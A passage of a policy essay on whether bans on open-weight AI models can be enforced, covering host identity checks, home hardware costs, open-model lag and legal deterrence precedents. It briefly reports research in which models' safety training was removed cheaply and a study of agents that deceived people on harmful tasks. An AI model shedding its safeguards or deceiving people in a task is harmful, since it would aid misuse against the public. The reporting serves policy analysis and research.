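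Foreign clouds are a larger gap for open models than for closed ones. No other cloud can lawfully offer OpenAI's closed models without its agreement, but a customer who is refused Kimi K3 by an American host can try a host in another country that has downloaded the same weights. The November rule reaches foreign data centres through their American chips, so it does not cover those that run on Chinese chips, and neither BIS nor Anthropic can make them check their customers' identities.

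Finally, KYC depends on a provider, and a person who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer has none, except perhaps the repository, which deals with them once. A repository could require identification before the download, which might discourage casual users and leave a record for the police. It would not affect copies that people pass on. Strict checks on hosted models could also push some people towards private machines, as a ban could.

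### Privacy and exclusion

To find the 100 forbidden users in the earlier example, the provider has to collect information about 999,900 other people. Many of them tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell their employer or their family. If someone steals records that identify users only by email address, the records may not reveal who asked about an abortion or a debt, but if the provider has also stored passports, the thief can connect those questions to a name and a face.

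In October 2025 the messaging company Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer-service supplier and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Discord had collected many of them to settle disputes about users' ages. A provider can reduce the risk of such a theft by paying a specialist to inspect the document, confirm that the customer passed and delete the image. But the specialist then becomes an attractive target for hackers, and a provider that no longer has the image may find it harder to show an official how it knew who its customer was.

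Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, most of them in poorer countries in Africa and South Asia. Others have a document the software can't read, or one from a country the provider doesn't support. A Chinese doctoral student in Toronto may lose access because of her passport, even if she can prove who she is.

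The incentives make this worse, because a host that wrongly accepts a forbidden customer may face a government penalty, while one that wrongly refuses an honest customer loses perhaps $20 a month. Banks have responded to similar incentives by closing the accounts of charities, money-transfer shops and whole categories of foreign clients, a practice known as de-risking. A small AI host with no compliance department would probably close the accounts of all customers from any country that caused it trouble.

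Identity checks are easier to justify for some services than for others. A company that rents a thousand advanced chips already signs contracts, undergoes credit checks and deals with a salesperson, so identifying its parent company adds little work. The same is largely true of a security firm that wants a model without the usual safeguards. But a passport check on somebody who wants help with a cover letter collects information the service has no other reason to hold, and the person the check is meant to stop can use an open model instead.

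## What an individual can run without a firm's help

When someone runs an open model at home, no hosting company can refuse them service, check their passport or log their questions. How much this weakens a ban depends on how good a model they can run, which is limited mainly by their computer's memory.

### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The amount depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and the number of bits each one takes up:

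memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs

30 × 10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 × 10⁹ bytes, or 15 GB.

That fits on a good consumer graphics card. The RTX 5090, the fastest one Nvidia sells, has 32 GB, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. A model with one trillion parameters needs

10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 × 10⁹ bytes, or 500 GB,

which would fill almost 16 of those cards.

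A running model also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) it has read or written, so longer conversations take more memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that 8,000 tokens take about 7 GB in a typical model of this kind and that other software takes another 2 GB. The 30-billion-parameter model then needs 15 + 7 + 2 = 24 GB, all the memory of the previous top card, the RTX 4090. Epoch estimates that the largest practical model has about 27 billion parameters on the 4090 and 40 billion on the 5090.

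Models that reason at length before answering need more memory. Epoch estimates that the stored results take up about 16 GB at 20,000 tokens, which would cut the limit for a 5090 to roughly 25 billion parameters. These limits are approximate because some newer designs store less.

Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, so the formula gives

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 TB.

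The real file is 1.56 TB, because the format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights and some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits. The weights alone would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, because it is divided into 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them at a time. This greatly reduces calculation but not storage, since the next token may need different experts. However, a patient user could keep the weights on an ordinary solid-state drive and load only those needed at each step. dsebastien's *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* mentions a related technique that runs trillion-parameter models on a Mac with 96 GB of memory.

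K3 would be very slow on such a machine. Each token needs about 58.5 GB of weights (104 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each), and a drive that reads 7 GB a second takes more than 8 seconds to supply them. A 500-token answer would take about 70 minutes. K3 always reasons before it answers, and if the reasoning and answer came to 20,000 tokens, the user would wait nearly two days. Keeping the most-used experts in memory would shorten the wait. Nobody would want to write software this way, but a person with one harmful question might tolerate the delay.

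K3 is an extreme case, since open models vary widely in size. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

### Buying, renting or using a host

Graphics cards have become much more expensive, but many people already own a card or laptop that can run a small model, because they bought it for games or work. A standard RTX 5090 cost $5,090 in September, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026), and The Next Web describes one version listed at nearly two and a half times Nvidia's original price. Manufacturers blame a shortage of memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reports that resellers were asking as much as $9,500. By the end of October, graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are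 Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

Buying enough hardware for K3 is out of the question for nearly everyone. The 49 cards would cost

49 × $5,090 = $249,410,

without the computers to put them in, and at full load they would draw about 28 kilowatts, far more than a household socket can supply. A buyer would do better with a server built for the purpose. Moonshot's page lists a Dell machine with Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of which hold about 2.3 TB between them. Such servers cost several hundred thousand dollars.

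Renting is far cheaper for occasional use. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics chips, recommends K3's predecessors K2.6 and K2.7 to people who want to run a model themselves, and advertises suitable chips from $1.09 an hour. If that is the price of one chip and the model needs eight, the customer pays $8.72 an hour, or about $35 for four hours. K3 would cost more because it needs newer chips or several linked machines.

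A commercial host is cheaper still for an ordinary user, because thousands of customers share the same machines. Thunder Compute gives the price of K3 as $3 per million tokens that the customer sends and $15 per million that the model writes. Someone who asks 50 questions a day, with 1,000 tokens in each question and 2,000 in each answer, pays

50 × (0.001 × $3 + 0.002 × $15) = $1.65 a day.

At that rate, the price of the 49 cards would pay for 414 years of questions.

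| Route | Approximate cost | Firm left to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the user's own computer | Nothing extra with a suitable machine, or $5,000 for a new card | None, once the user has the file |
| Kimi K3 on the user's own hardware | $250,000 or more | The hardware seller, at the time of sale |
| Trillion-parameter model on rented chips | $9 an hour | The cloud company, during the rental |
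| Kimi K3 through a commercial host | $1.65 a day | The host, at every request |

The cloud company is less able than the host to enforce a ban. It knows who pays and for how many hours, but the customer chooses the software, and the company may not know it is K3 without inspecting the machine. If the government bans hosting but not the rental of chips, a fairly skilled user can rent a machine, copy the weights onto it and keep using K3 at a higher price. To stop this, the cloud company would need to check what its customers run as well as who they are.

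### How far open models trail closed ones

Small models that people can run at home are not years behind the best hosted ones, so they could pose a threat to a ban.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a comparison of open and closed models based on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average difference in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate of the gap, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have not been catching up on this measure.

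The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that can instead make the gap look larger than it is. The first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky, and closed models get more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them than open ones.

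Open models can also be only a few months behind closed models but much less capable, if the closed models have just improved quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index to calculate that, in June, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60.

For a ban aimed at hacking, cyber ability matters more than average ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the four-to-seven-month gap in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated networks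 had no defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly behind the best closed American models.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open and closed models in cyber abilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. General scores can be a poor guide to these abilities. K3 comes close to the best closed models on many of the tests that Moonshot reports, but Axios reported that a joint British and American evaluation found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

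#### From the frontier to a home computer

The best open models are usually too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for a model that fits on one consumer graphics card to match the best model of any kind. Epoch fitted one trend line to the best scores of small open models and another to the best scores overall, then measured the average time between them. The lag was 6.3 months on a broad index, a little over 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

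That estimate is more than a year old and assumed a card costing less than $2,500. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a more recent article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026, but the best model's score on an index of general ability rose from 10 to 47. Most of that improvement did not require 128 GB. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up 15 GB, so it also runs on a gaming card.

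The scores come from uncompressed models on hosts' servers, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy at home typically scores 1 to 3 points lower. The article also treats a doubled score as doubled intelligence, which is hard to justify because nobody knows how much more able a model with 40 points is than one with 20. Still, the laptop's owner got a much better model without buying anything.

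Epoch measures the consumer lag from the best closed model, so it already includes the time open models take to catch up. On these averages, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January would appear in a large open model between May and July, and in a model that runs on a gaming computer between July and the following January.

### How long a ban can delay access

If a ban on hosting worked perfectly, most people would lose K3 until they could afford to run something as good at home. A rough estimate of the delay needs three numbers: what the hardware costs now (C), what the person can spend (B), and the factor by which the cost falls each year (r):

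delay in years = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(r)

The hardware to run K3 costs about $250,000, and an enthusiast might spend $5,000, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 50 before an enthusiast can afford it. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If hardware costs for a given ability fall tenfold every two years, the yearly factor r is about 3.16 and the delay is 3.4 years. If they fall tenfold every year, the delay is 1.7 years.

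The price of tokens is only a rough guide to the cost of running a model at home. Token prices can fall because hosts compete or share each machine among more customers, and neither helps someone with a single computer. Graphics cards have also become more expensive. The cost of running a model of a given ability at home has fallen because models need less memory, but it will keep falling only if memory needs shrink faster than card prices rise.

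Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That is longer than the lag Epoch measured, even though Osman's business is local AI, which might favor an optimistic forecast. The longer estimate may reflect the gap Epoch warns about between passing a test and doing a job.

A hosting ban might therefore keep K3's abilities off home computers for between several months and three or four years. The low estimate is based on benchmark scores and the high one on a guess about costs. But the ban would delay a person who finds a foreign host by only a few hours.

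Some researchers expect the advantage of expensive models to shrink. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes a theoretical model in which extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, so low-budget AI approaches the performance of high-budget AI, at least on prominent measures. If that is right, a ban on large models would protect less each year. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Small models improved very quickly, but the gap between open and closed models did not close. In April, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

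Even a one-year gap could be valuable if people use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A hosting ban could extend that time against attackers with little money or skill, but would hardly extend it against a criminal group that can pay for a server.

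### One copy or thousands

A person with one graphics card can chat with a model or leave an agent working overnight, but running thousands of agents on a model as large as K3 takes far more hardware. If one B300 server could run 50 of these agents at a usable speed, which is only a guess, 5,000 agents would need 100 servers. Those would cost tens of millions of dollars and draw more than a megawatt, about as much as a thousand American homes. The chip seller, the landlord and the electricity company would all know that someone was running a data centre, though they might not know its purpose.

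Using a host is far cheaper but leaves a large record. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A thousand such runs would cost $46,000 or $1,190, but they would also send 100 billion tokens through the host, which would almost certainly notice that much traffic from one customer.

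Small models weaken the assumption that misuse on a large scale needs a data centre. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps on harmful tasks. Specialised small open models succeeded about as often as commercial ones, and the fastest took 44 seconds a task, less than a human. It fits on a single RTX 4090. Working without a break, it could attempt

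86,400 seconds ÷ 44 ≈ 1,960 tasks a day.

The electricity would cost a few dollars at most. The operator would still need accounts on the apps, and an app company may notice an account that works all night at the same pace. Shops, banks and social networks may be better placed than AI companies to catch this kind of misuse.

An operator can also divide the work. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several parties can run a model in parallel, and that one agent can store its results for another to use later. A hundred people with one graphics card each would be hard to distinguish from hobbyists. But they would have to trust one another, and the arrangement works only for models small enough for their cards.

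#### Changing a model and training one

The computing needed to change a model depends on the size of the change, and removing safeguards takes very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open model, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar to other models with about a hundred examples. The models already had the abilities their safeguards blocked, so the researchers only had to make them stop refusing.

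A model as large as K3 would cost more to adjust because the computer has to hold the weights in memory while it changes them. But only one person has to do this and publish the result, so the state would have to detect a single small job somewhere in the world.

Training a new model from scratch is much harder to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 460 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need

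5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 1,865 chips.

That is about two and a half times the number of H200s needed to reach the data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule. An individual can't do this alone, and even a well-funded group would need sellers or cloud companies to supply the chips. Rules on firms are therefore much better at controlling who trains powerful models than who runs them.

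### Which harms need scale

Some harms require only one copy of a model and very little computing. A person who wants instructions for making a poison or a pathogen needs to ask only a few dozen questions, and slow answers are as dangerous as fast ones. Someone who wants to harass a former partner with fake messages needs only a small model. Rules on hosts can't prevent these harms if a model that fits on a gaming card can provide the help well enough. If only a model like K3 can, the rules keep most people from getting that help until smaller models can provide it too.

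Other harms need many copies of a large model or a long run of one. A group would need servers or a hosting company to break into thousands of companies at once with the strongest open model, or to have AI agents carry out research on better AI. Rules on firms help most in these cases, because the group has to buy or rent something conspicuous. The phone agents suggest that one graphics card may be enough for much of mass fraud, which once seemed to be another such case.

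Hacking can also do great damage with little computing, because millions of people use the same software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could study them to find the flaws. Many individuals could afford $1,000, and a host would not find a bill of that size unusual. The attack would then work on every computer that had not yet received the update. Mozilla could reduce this danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users, which would work equally well against attackers who use a host and those who run the model themselves.

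## Whether individuals can be deterred

Rules on hosts don't affect someone who already has a model at home, so a government that wants to stop that person has to threaten punishment. No government appears to have punished anyone for keeping an ordinary AI model. But states and rights holders have pursued people over other files that were easy to copy, and in some cases this changed people's behavior.

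### The PGP investigation

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts messages and files. US law at the time banned the export of strong encryption without a licence. In June 1991 somebody (a friend of Zimmermann's, according to The Independent) posted PGP to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that people in many countries could read. Americans could lawfully own and use PGP, so the only possible offence was letting it go abroad.

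The government began to investigate in 1993, when the program had been online for about two years. In *PGP Customs investigation subpoena*, sent to an internet mailing list that September, Zimmermann (1993) said that he was the principal target and that his lawyer would set up a defence fund. The investigation did not stop others from distributing PGP. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began offering it to Americans in 1994.

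On 11 January 1996, when people all over the world could already download PGP, a federal prosecutor in California announced that he was dropping the Zimmermann case. The government charged nobody and gave no reasons. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) notes that Zimmermann had always denied putting the software on the internet. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes his lawyer, Philip Dubois, as saying that Zimmermann never intentionally exported the program but "gave it to friends".

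Zimmermann was about as easy to find as an individual can be, since he had put his name on the program, but prosecutors still brought no charge in more than two years. They may still have frightened other programmers. The writer Simson Garfinkel, quoted in Associated Press' *AP story on PGP* (1996), thought the government wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but still wanted "everyone scared". Dubois warned in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end* that exporting encryption was still illegal and that anyone who did it would probably be prosecuted. Nobody knows how many programmers kept their work to themselves as a result.

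### The music industry's lawsuits

The American music industry pursued far more people. On 8 September 2003 record companies, acting through the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), sued 261 people for sharing songs on peer-to-peer networks, according to *RIAA v. The People*, the digital-rights group EFF's critical history of the campaign. Over five years the companies sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people.

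When someone shared songs, the industry's investigators could see the songs and the computer's internet address, but not the person's name. The companies therefore sued an unnamed "John Doe" and asked the court to make the internet provider identify the customer. Law Journal Newsletters' *RIAA Sues More U.S. File Sharers As Study Shows Infringement in Decline* (2004) reported 2,454 suits by the spring of 2004, of which 437 had been settled for about $3,000 each. A person who only downloaded songs was much harder to catch than one who shared them.

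Very few defendants went to trial. In 2007 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas of Minnesota to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, or $9,250 a song (*Year in Review*, 2008). The judge later granted her a new trial, but after two retrials an appeals court restored the original sum in 2012.

The typical threat was much smaller than that verdict suggests. About 35 million Americans were downloading music in the spring of 2003. If 30,000 of them each paid a $3,000 settlement, the average cost of the campaign to a downloader was

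30,000 ÷ 35,000,000 × $3,000 ≈ $2.57

over five years, less than the price of three songs in Apple's online store. On the simple deterrence formula, hardly anybody should have stopped.

#### How much sharing fell

Many people stopped downloading music, or at least told researchers that they had. A telephone survey of 1,358 internet users by the Pew Internet & American Life Project found that the share who downloaded music had fallen from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14%, or from about 35 million people to 18 million (Mark, 2004, *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads*). *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2004) reports that a fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said they did so less often because of the recording industry's lawsuits.

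The survey probably exaggerates the drop, because people who had just heard that record companies were suing downloaders had a good reason to lie to an interviewer. But the measurement company comScore also found significant declines, so at least part of the drop was probably real. Apple's music store, which opened in April 2003, may have contributed by giving people a convenient legal alternative. Most people had no idea how likely they were to be sued, and news reports about children and grandparents in court may have made the risk seem much higher than it was.

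Other researchers tracked the behaviour of more than 2,000 file sharers instead of asking them about it. Freezenet's sceptical review, *What Filesharing Studies Really Say*, quotes their results. After the RIAA announced that it would sue, people went online less often but shared more files when they did. The number of files shared rose again when the RIAA's legal strategy later suffered a setback. The researchers concluded that a significant number of people had changed their behaviour because of the threats, but plenty of music was still available on the networks. A newcomer could find a popular song as long as some sharers remained.

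The effect also seems to have been narrow and temporary. *Lesson Spurned*, a study of internet users' reactions to the suits, found that people knew the industry was suing only over music. They downloaded less music but kept swapping films and software, and the effect on music slowly wore off. Most were probably just avoiding the files that could get them sued, since if the suits had taught them to respect copyright, they would presumably have shared fewer films as well.

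France tried a gentler system that sent people warnings and took legal action only after a third violation. La Quadrature du Net's *Studies on file sharing*, a collection kept by a French digital-rights group, includes a survey-based study that found no substantial deterrent effect. People who knew more about the law and about other ways to get files switched to channels the authorities didn't monitor. A ban on AI models that punished people for using torrents could have the same result.

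*Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation* (Gain, 2008) reports that in October 2008 each side was claiming to have won. Two months later, after five years of suing individuals, the RIAA said it would stop suing them in large numbers and seek the cooperation of internet providers instead.

### The Defense Distributed gun files

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people can make with a 3D printer. Citing arms-export rules, the State Department ordered the company to remove them (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The company obeyed within days. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on other sites.

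The company sued, and in 2018 the Trump administration settled and allowed it to publish again. The files reappeared on 27 July. *Misinformation, Panic and 3D Printed Guns* reports at least 2,500 downloads before several states went to court and the company took the files down. Other people then posted them at CodeIsFreeSpeech.com. Washington State's Attorney General, Bob Ferguson, said that anyone still sharing the plans online was breaking federal export law (The Washington Times, 2018). But the federal government argued in court that it could not prevent private individuals from sharing the files within the United States, as The Washington Times reported later that month.

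On 27 August a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, extended the ban on publishing the files online. Lasnik wrote in the order that people could still email or mail them, because the export rules applied to posting them where foreigners could get them (Marfa Public Radio, 2018). Defense Distributed started selling the files by post. By the next day it had more than 600 orders for 10 designs, and it had raised over $200,000 in a week because of the publicity (Carrier Management, 2018). When a reporter asked Senator Edward Markey what could be done about the many files already online, he replied that the penalties were still to be determined (The Washington Times, December 2018).

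New Jersey had more success with the company itself. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, and in November the legislature made it a crime to send such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law also forbids unlicensed people to print guns, but its provision on files covers only distributing them, not keeping them. According to Judge Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the company took the files off its website by the attorney general's deadline and mailed them to customers on USB drives until November. It resumed distributing files online in 2020, but it now screens customers and refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

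The company also challenged the law. On 12 February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its case because the company had not given enough facts to show that its code was protected speech. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case.

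New Jersey therefore got the best-known distributor to turn away the customers the state was worried about. Residents can still look for copies of the gun files on other sites or get one from a friend in Pennsylvania, but they then have to print and assemble the gun, and police can seize it. A downloaded AI model is already the working product, and it may never leave a physical object for police to find.

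### Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI

On 29 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's popular chatbot sent American technology shares plunging, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut the United States off from Chinese AI. Many people read the bill as making it a crime to download DeepSeek. *Hawley's AI Bill Proposes Jail for Downloading Chinese AI Models*, an anonymous web page, gives the penalty as up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both.

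The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban the "importation" into the United States of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. The bill does not define importation or mention downloading, but downloading a file from a server in China could plausibly count. For penalties it refers to the Export Control Reform Act, which sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual who wilfully breaks the law. Prosecutors would generally have to prove that the person knew the download was illegal. Someone who didn't know could still face a civil penalty of up to $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a free download would be the $300,000.

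The bill would not make it a crime to possess a model. Someone who had downloaded DeepSeek before the deadline could keep using it, and copying it from a neighbour's disk would probably not be an import. It is less clear whether an American could legally download it from a repository's server in Virginia, since somebody else would have brought the file into the country. Prosecutors would have to find out when the file arrived and where it came from, and the file might not show either.

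The bill's definitions are also very broad. The ban covers any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and the definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to help make decisions. Read literally, that could include a Chinese spreadsheet program. The bill would also ban exports of the same technology to China, so an American who improved a DeepSeek model and posted the result publicly might break the law again.

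The bill would also forbid Americans to work on AI with Chinese universities or companies, or to transfer information about AI research directly to or from China. Individuals could be fined up to $1 million and organisations up to $100 million, and offenders would lose federal contracts and grants. The offences would become grounds for deporting immigrants, including permanent residents. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that the bill could damage the American innovation and technical dominance it is meant to protect.

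The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed its status as introduced. Like the other pending bills, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The UK offence of possessing an image generator

The United Kingdom has passed a much narrower law, aimed at AI image models adapted specifically to produce sexual images of children. People often make these models by retraining an open one. The images were already illegal, but the tools used to make them were not necessarily illegal. According to Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, reports of AI-generated abuse material to a British watchdog rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

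The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating such images. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence should cover an adapter as well as a full set of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The definition depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary image model that a skilled user could misuse, but it does cover a version that someone has retrained for that misuse. This spares the millions of people who use image models for other things. But prosecutors have to show what a file was made for, which is easy if its maker advertised it on a forum for abusers and harder if the file has an innocent name and no description.

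A defendant has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was, or that somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover preventing or investigating crime and the work of the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A website that stores a user's file is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out.

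Parliament passed the law on 29 April 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, explains that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. On 25 August the official text still marked the new offence as not in force anywhere in the United Kingdom. Prosecutors cannot charge anyone with the offence until ministers bring it into force, so nobody had been prosecuted for it by that date. Prosecutors can still use older laws against people who make or keep the images.

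### What a possession offence can add

Even if police can't look for a file on millions of computers, they may find it on a computer they are searching for another reason. Suppose 5,000 people hold an illegal image generator, and police search the computers of 500 of them each year on suspicion of having illegal images. Each holder's yearly chance of detection is one in 10, compared with one in 2,000 for the downloaders in the earlier example of a popular model, and the police need no extra investigators. The same logic applies whenever the people who want a file are likely to attract police attention for something else.

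The charge is most useful when police find the tool but little else. The suspect may have deleted the images or not yet made any. British law already treats some terrorist manuals this way. It is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, so police can arrest someone who has collected bomb instructions but hasn't built a bomb. A similar offence could cover possessing a model retrained to help people make biological weapons.

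A possession offence can also lead firms to act. Many repositories will remove a file that is clearly illegal to possess more readily than one that is merely unpleasant. Under the UK law, a report from a child-protection charity could be enough to give a website knowledge of what it is storing, and it must then remove the file promptly to keep its legal protection. The police would not have to identify anyone who downloaded it. This effect on websites may be larger than the effect of the prison sentence on individuals.

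Some people will also obey because the file is illegal. Forum moderators can ban links to it without a long argument, and a university can tell students that they may be disciplined for having it. It is hard to know how much this matters. The music lawsuits suggest the effect is small, since people who had stopped downloading songs kept swapping films. But few people ever thought that sharing a song was seriously wrong. Nearly everyone already condemns the sexual abuse of children, so a law on image generators, unlike one against Qwen, would support an existing norm.

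### What it costs

When millions of people break a law, officials have to choose whom to punish. EFF described the people sued for sharing music as "a random selection", including children, grandparents and unemployed single mothers. Random punishment seems unfair to the people punished, but deliberate selection may be worse. If a million people had an illegal copy of DeepSeek, a prosecutor could find a critic of the government, or an immigrant whom officials wanted to deport, and charge that person with an offence that many others had also committed. The court might never learn why the prosecutor chose that defendant.

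The searches would be intrusive too. To find out whether someone has a model, police have to examine the whole computer, because the owner may have renamed, compressed or encrypted the file. While searching, they may see medical records, letters and work unrelated to AI. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Act gives border officers a new power to require a traveller to unlock a phone or computer if they reasonably suspect that it contains child sexual abuse images, and refusing is an offence. That power may be proportionate for such a serious crime, but officers would rarely have reason to suspect that a traveller's laptop contained a Chinese chatbot, so they would have to search people more or less at random or not search for the file at all.

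Researchers may also avoid banned files even when their work would help the government. Someone has to run a model to find out how dangerous it is. According to Briefly, the UK government had to give designated AI companies and child-safety organisations permission to test whether models could create abuse images, because making or possessing them is a crime even for testers. A university researcher who wants to study an illegal image generator would have to persuade a court that the work counted as preventing crime, and may decide to study something else.

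Hawley's bill has no comparable defence for research. An American laboratory could not download a new Chinese model to examine it for hidden faults without legal risk, so fewer people would be able to warn the government about the models it feared. A law could exempt approved researchers, but hobbyists and unknown students, who sometimes find faults that experts miss, probably would not qualify. The PGP case also shows that people can suffer without being convicted. Zimmermann needed lawyers and a defence fund for more than two years, though the government never charged him.

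### When a threat is likely to work

The cases differ in how narrowly the law defined the file, how many people wanted it, and whether those people were already attracting police attention.

| Case | What was or would be illegal | Demand | Holders already under investigation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Exporting one kind of software | Users worldwide | No | No charges, and the program spread |
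| Music | Sharing almost any commercial song | About 35 million Americans in 2003 | No | Use fell sharply, but the effect wore off |
| Gun files in New Jersey | Sending files for printing guns or parts to unlicensed people | Thousands or more | Mostly not | The main distributor screened customers, but copies remained elsewhere |
| Chinese AI under Hawley's bill | Importing almost anything related to AI | Probably millions | No | Still in committee in August 2026 |
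| UK image generators | Making, having or supplying tools made or adapted for abuse images | Probably few people | Often | Not yet in force in August 2026 |

The UK offence is the most likely to deter people, although nobody can yet measure its effect. The file it bans has almost no innocent use, so lawmakers can forbid it without threatening ordinary people, and many of those who want it already risk being searched. A law against a model retrained solely to write extortion messages might work similarly, because police who arrest members of a fraud gang will examine their computers anyway.

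For a popular general-purpose model such as Qwen, the music lawsuits are a better guide. A few hundred well-publicised cases might persuade many casual users to delete it, particularly if they could easily switch to a legal model of similar quality. But the effect would probably fade as people learned how rarely anyone got caught, and the most committed users would be the last to stop. The government would have to keep prosecuting people for years, most of whom had done no harm, and juries seem unlikely to send people to prison for using a Chinese model for ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday.

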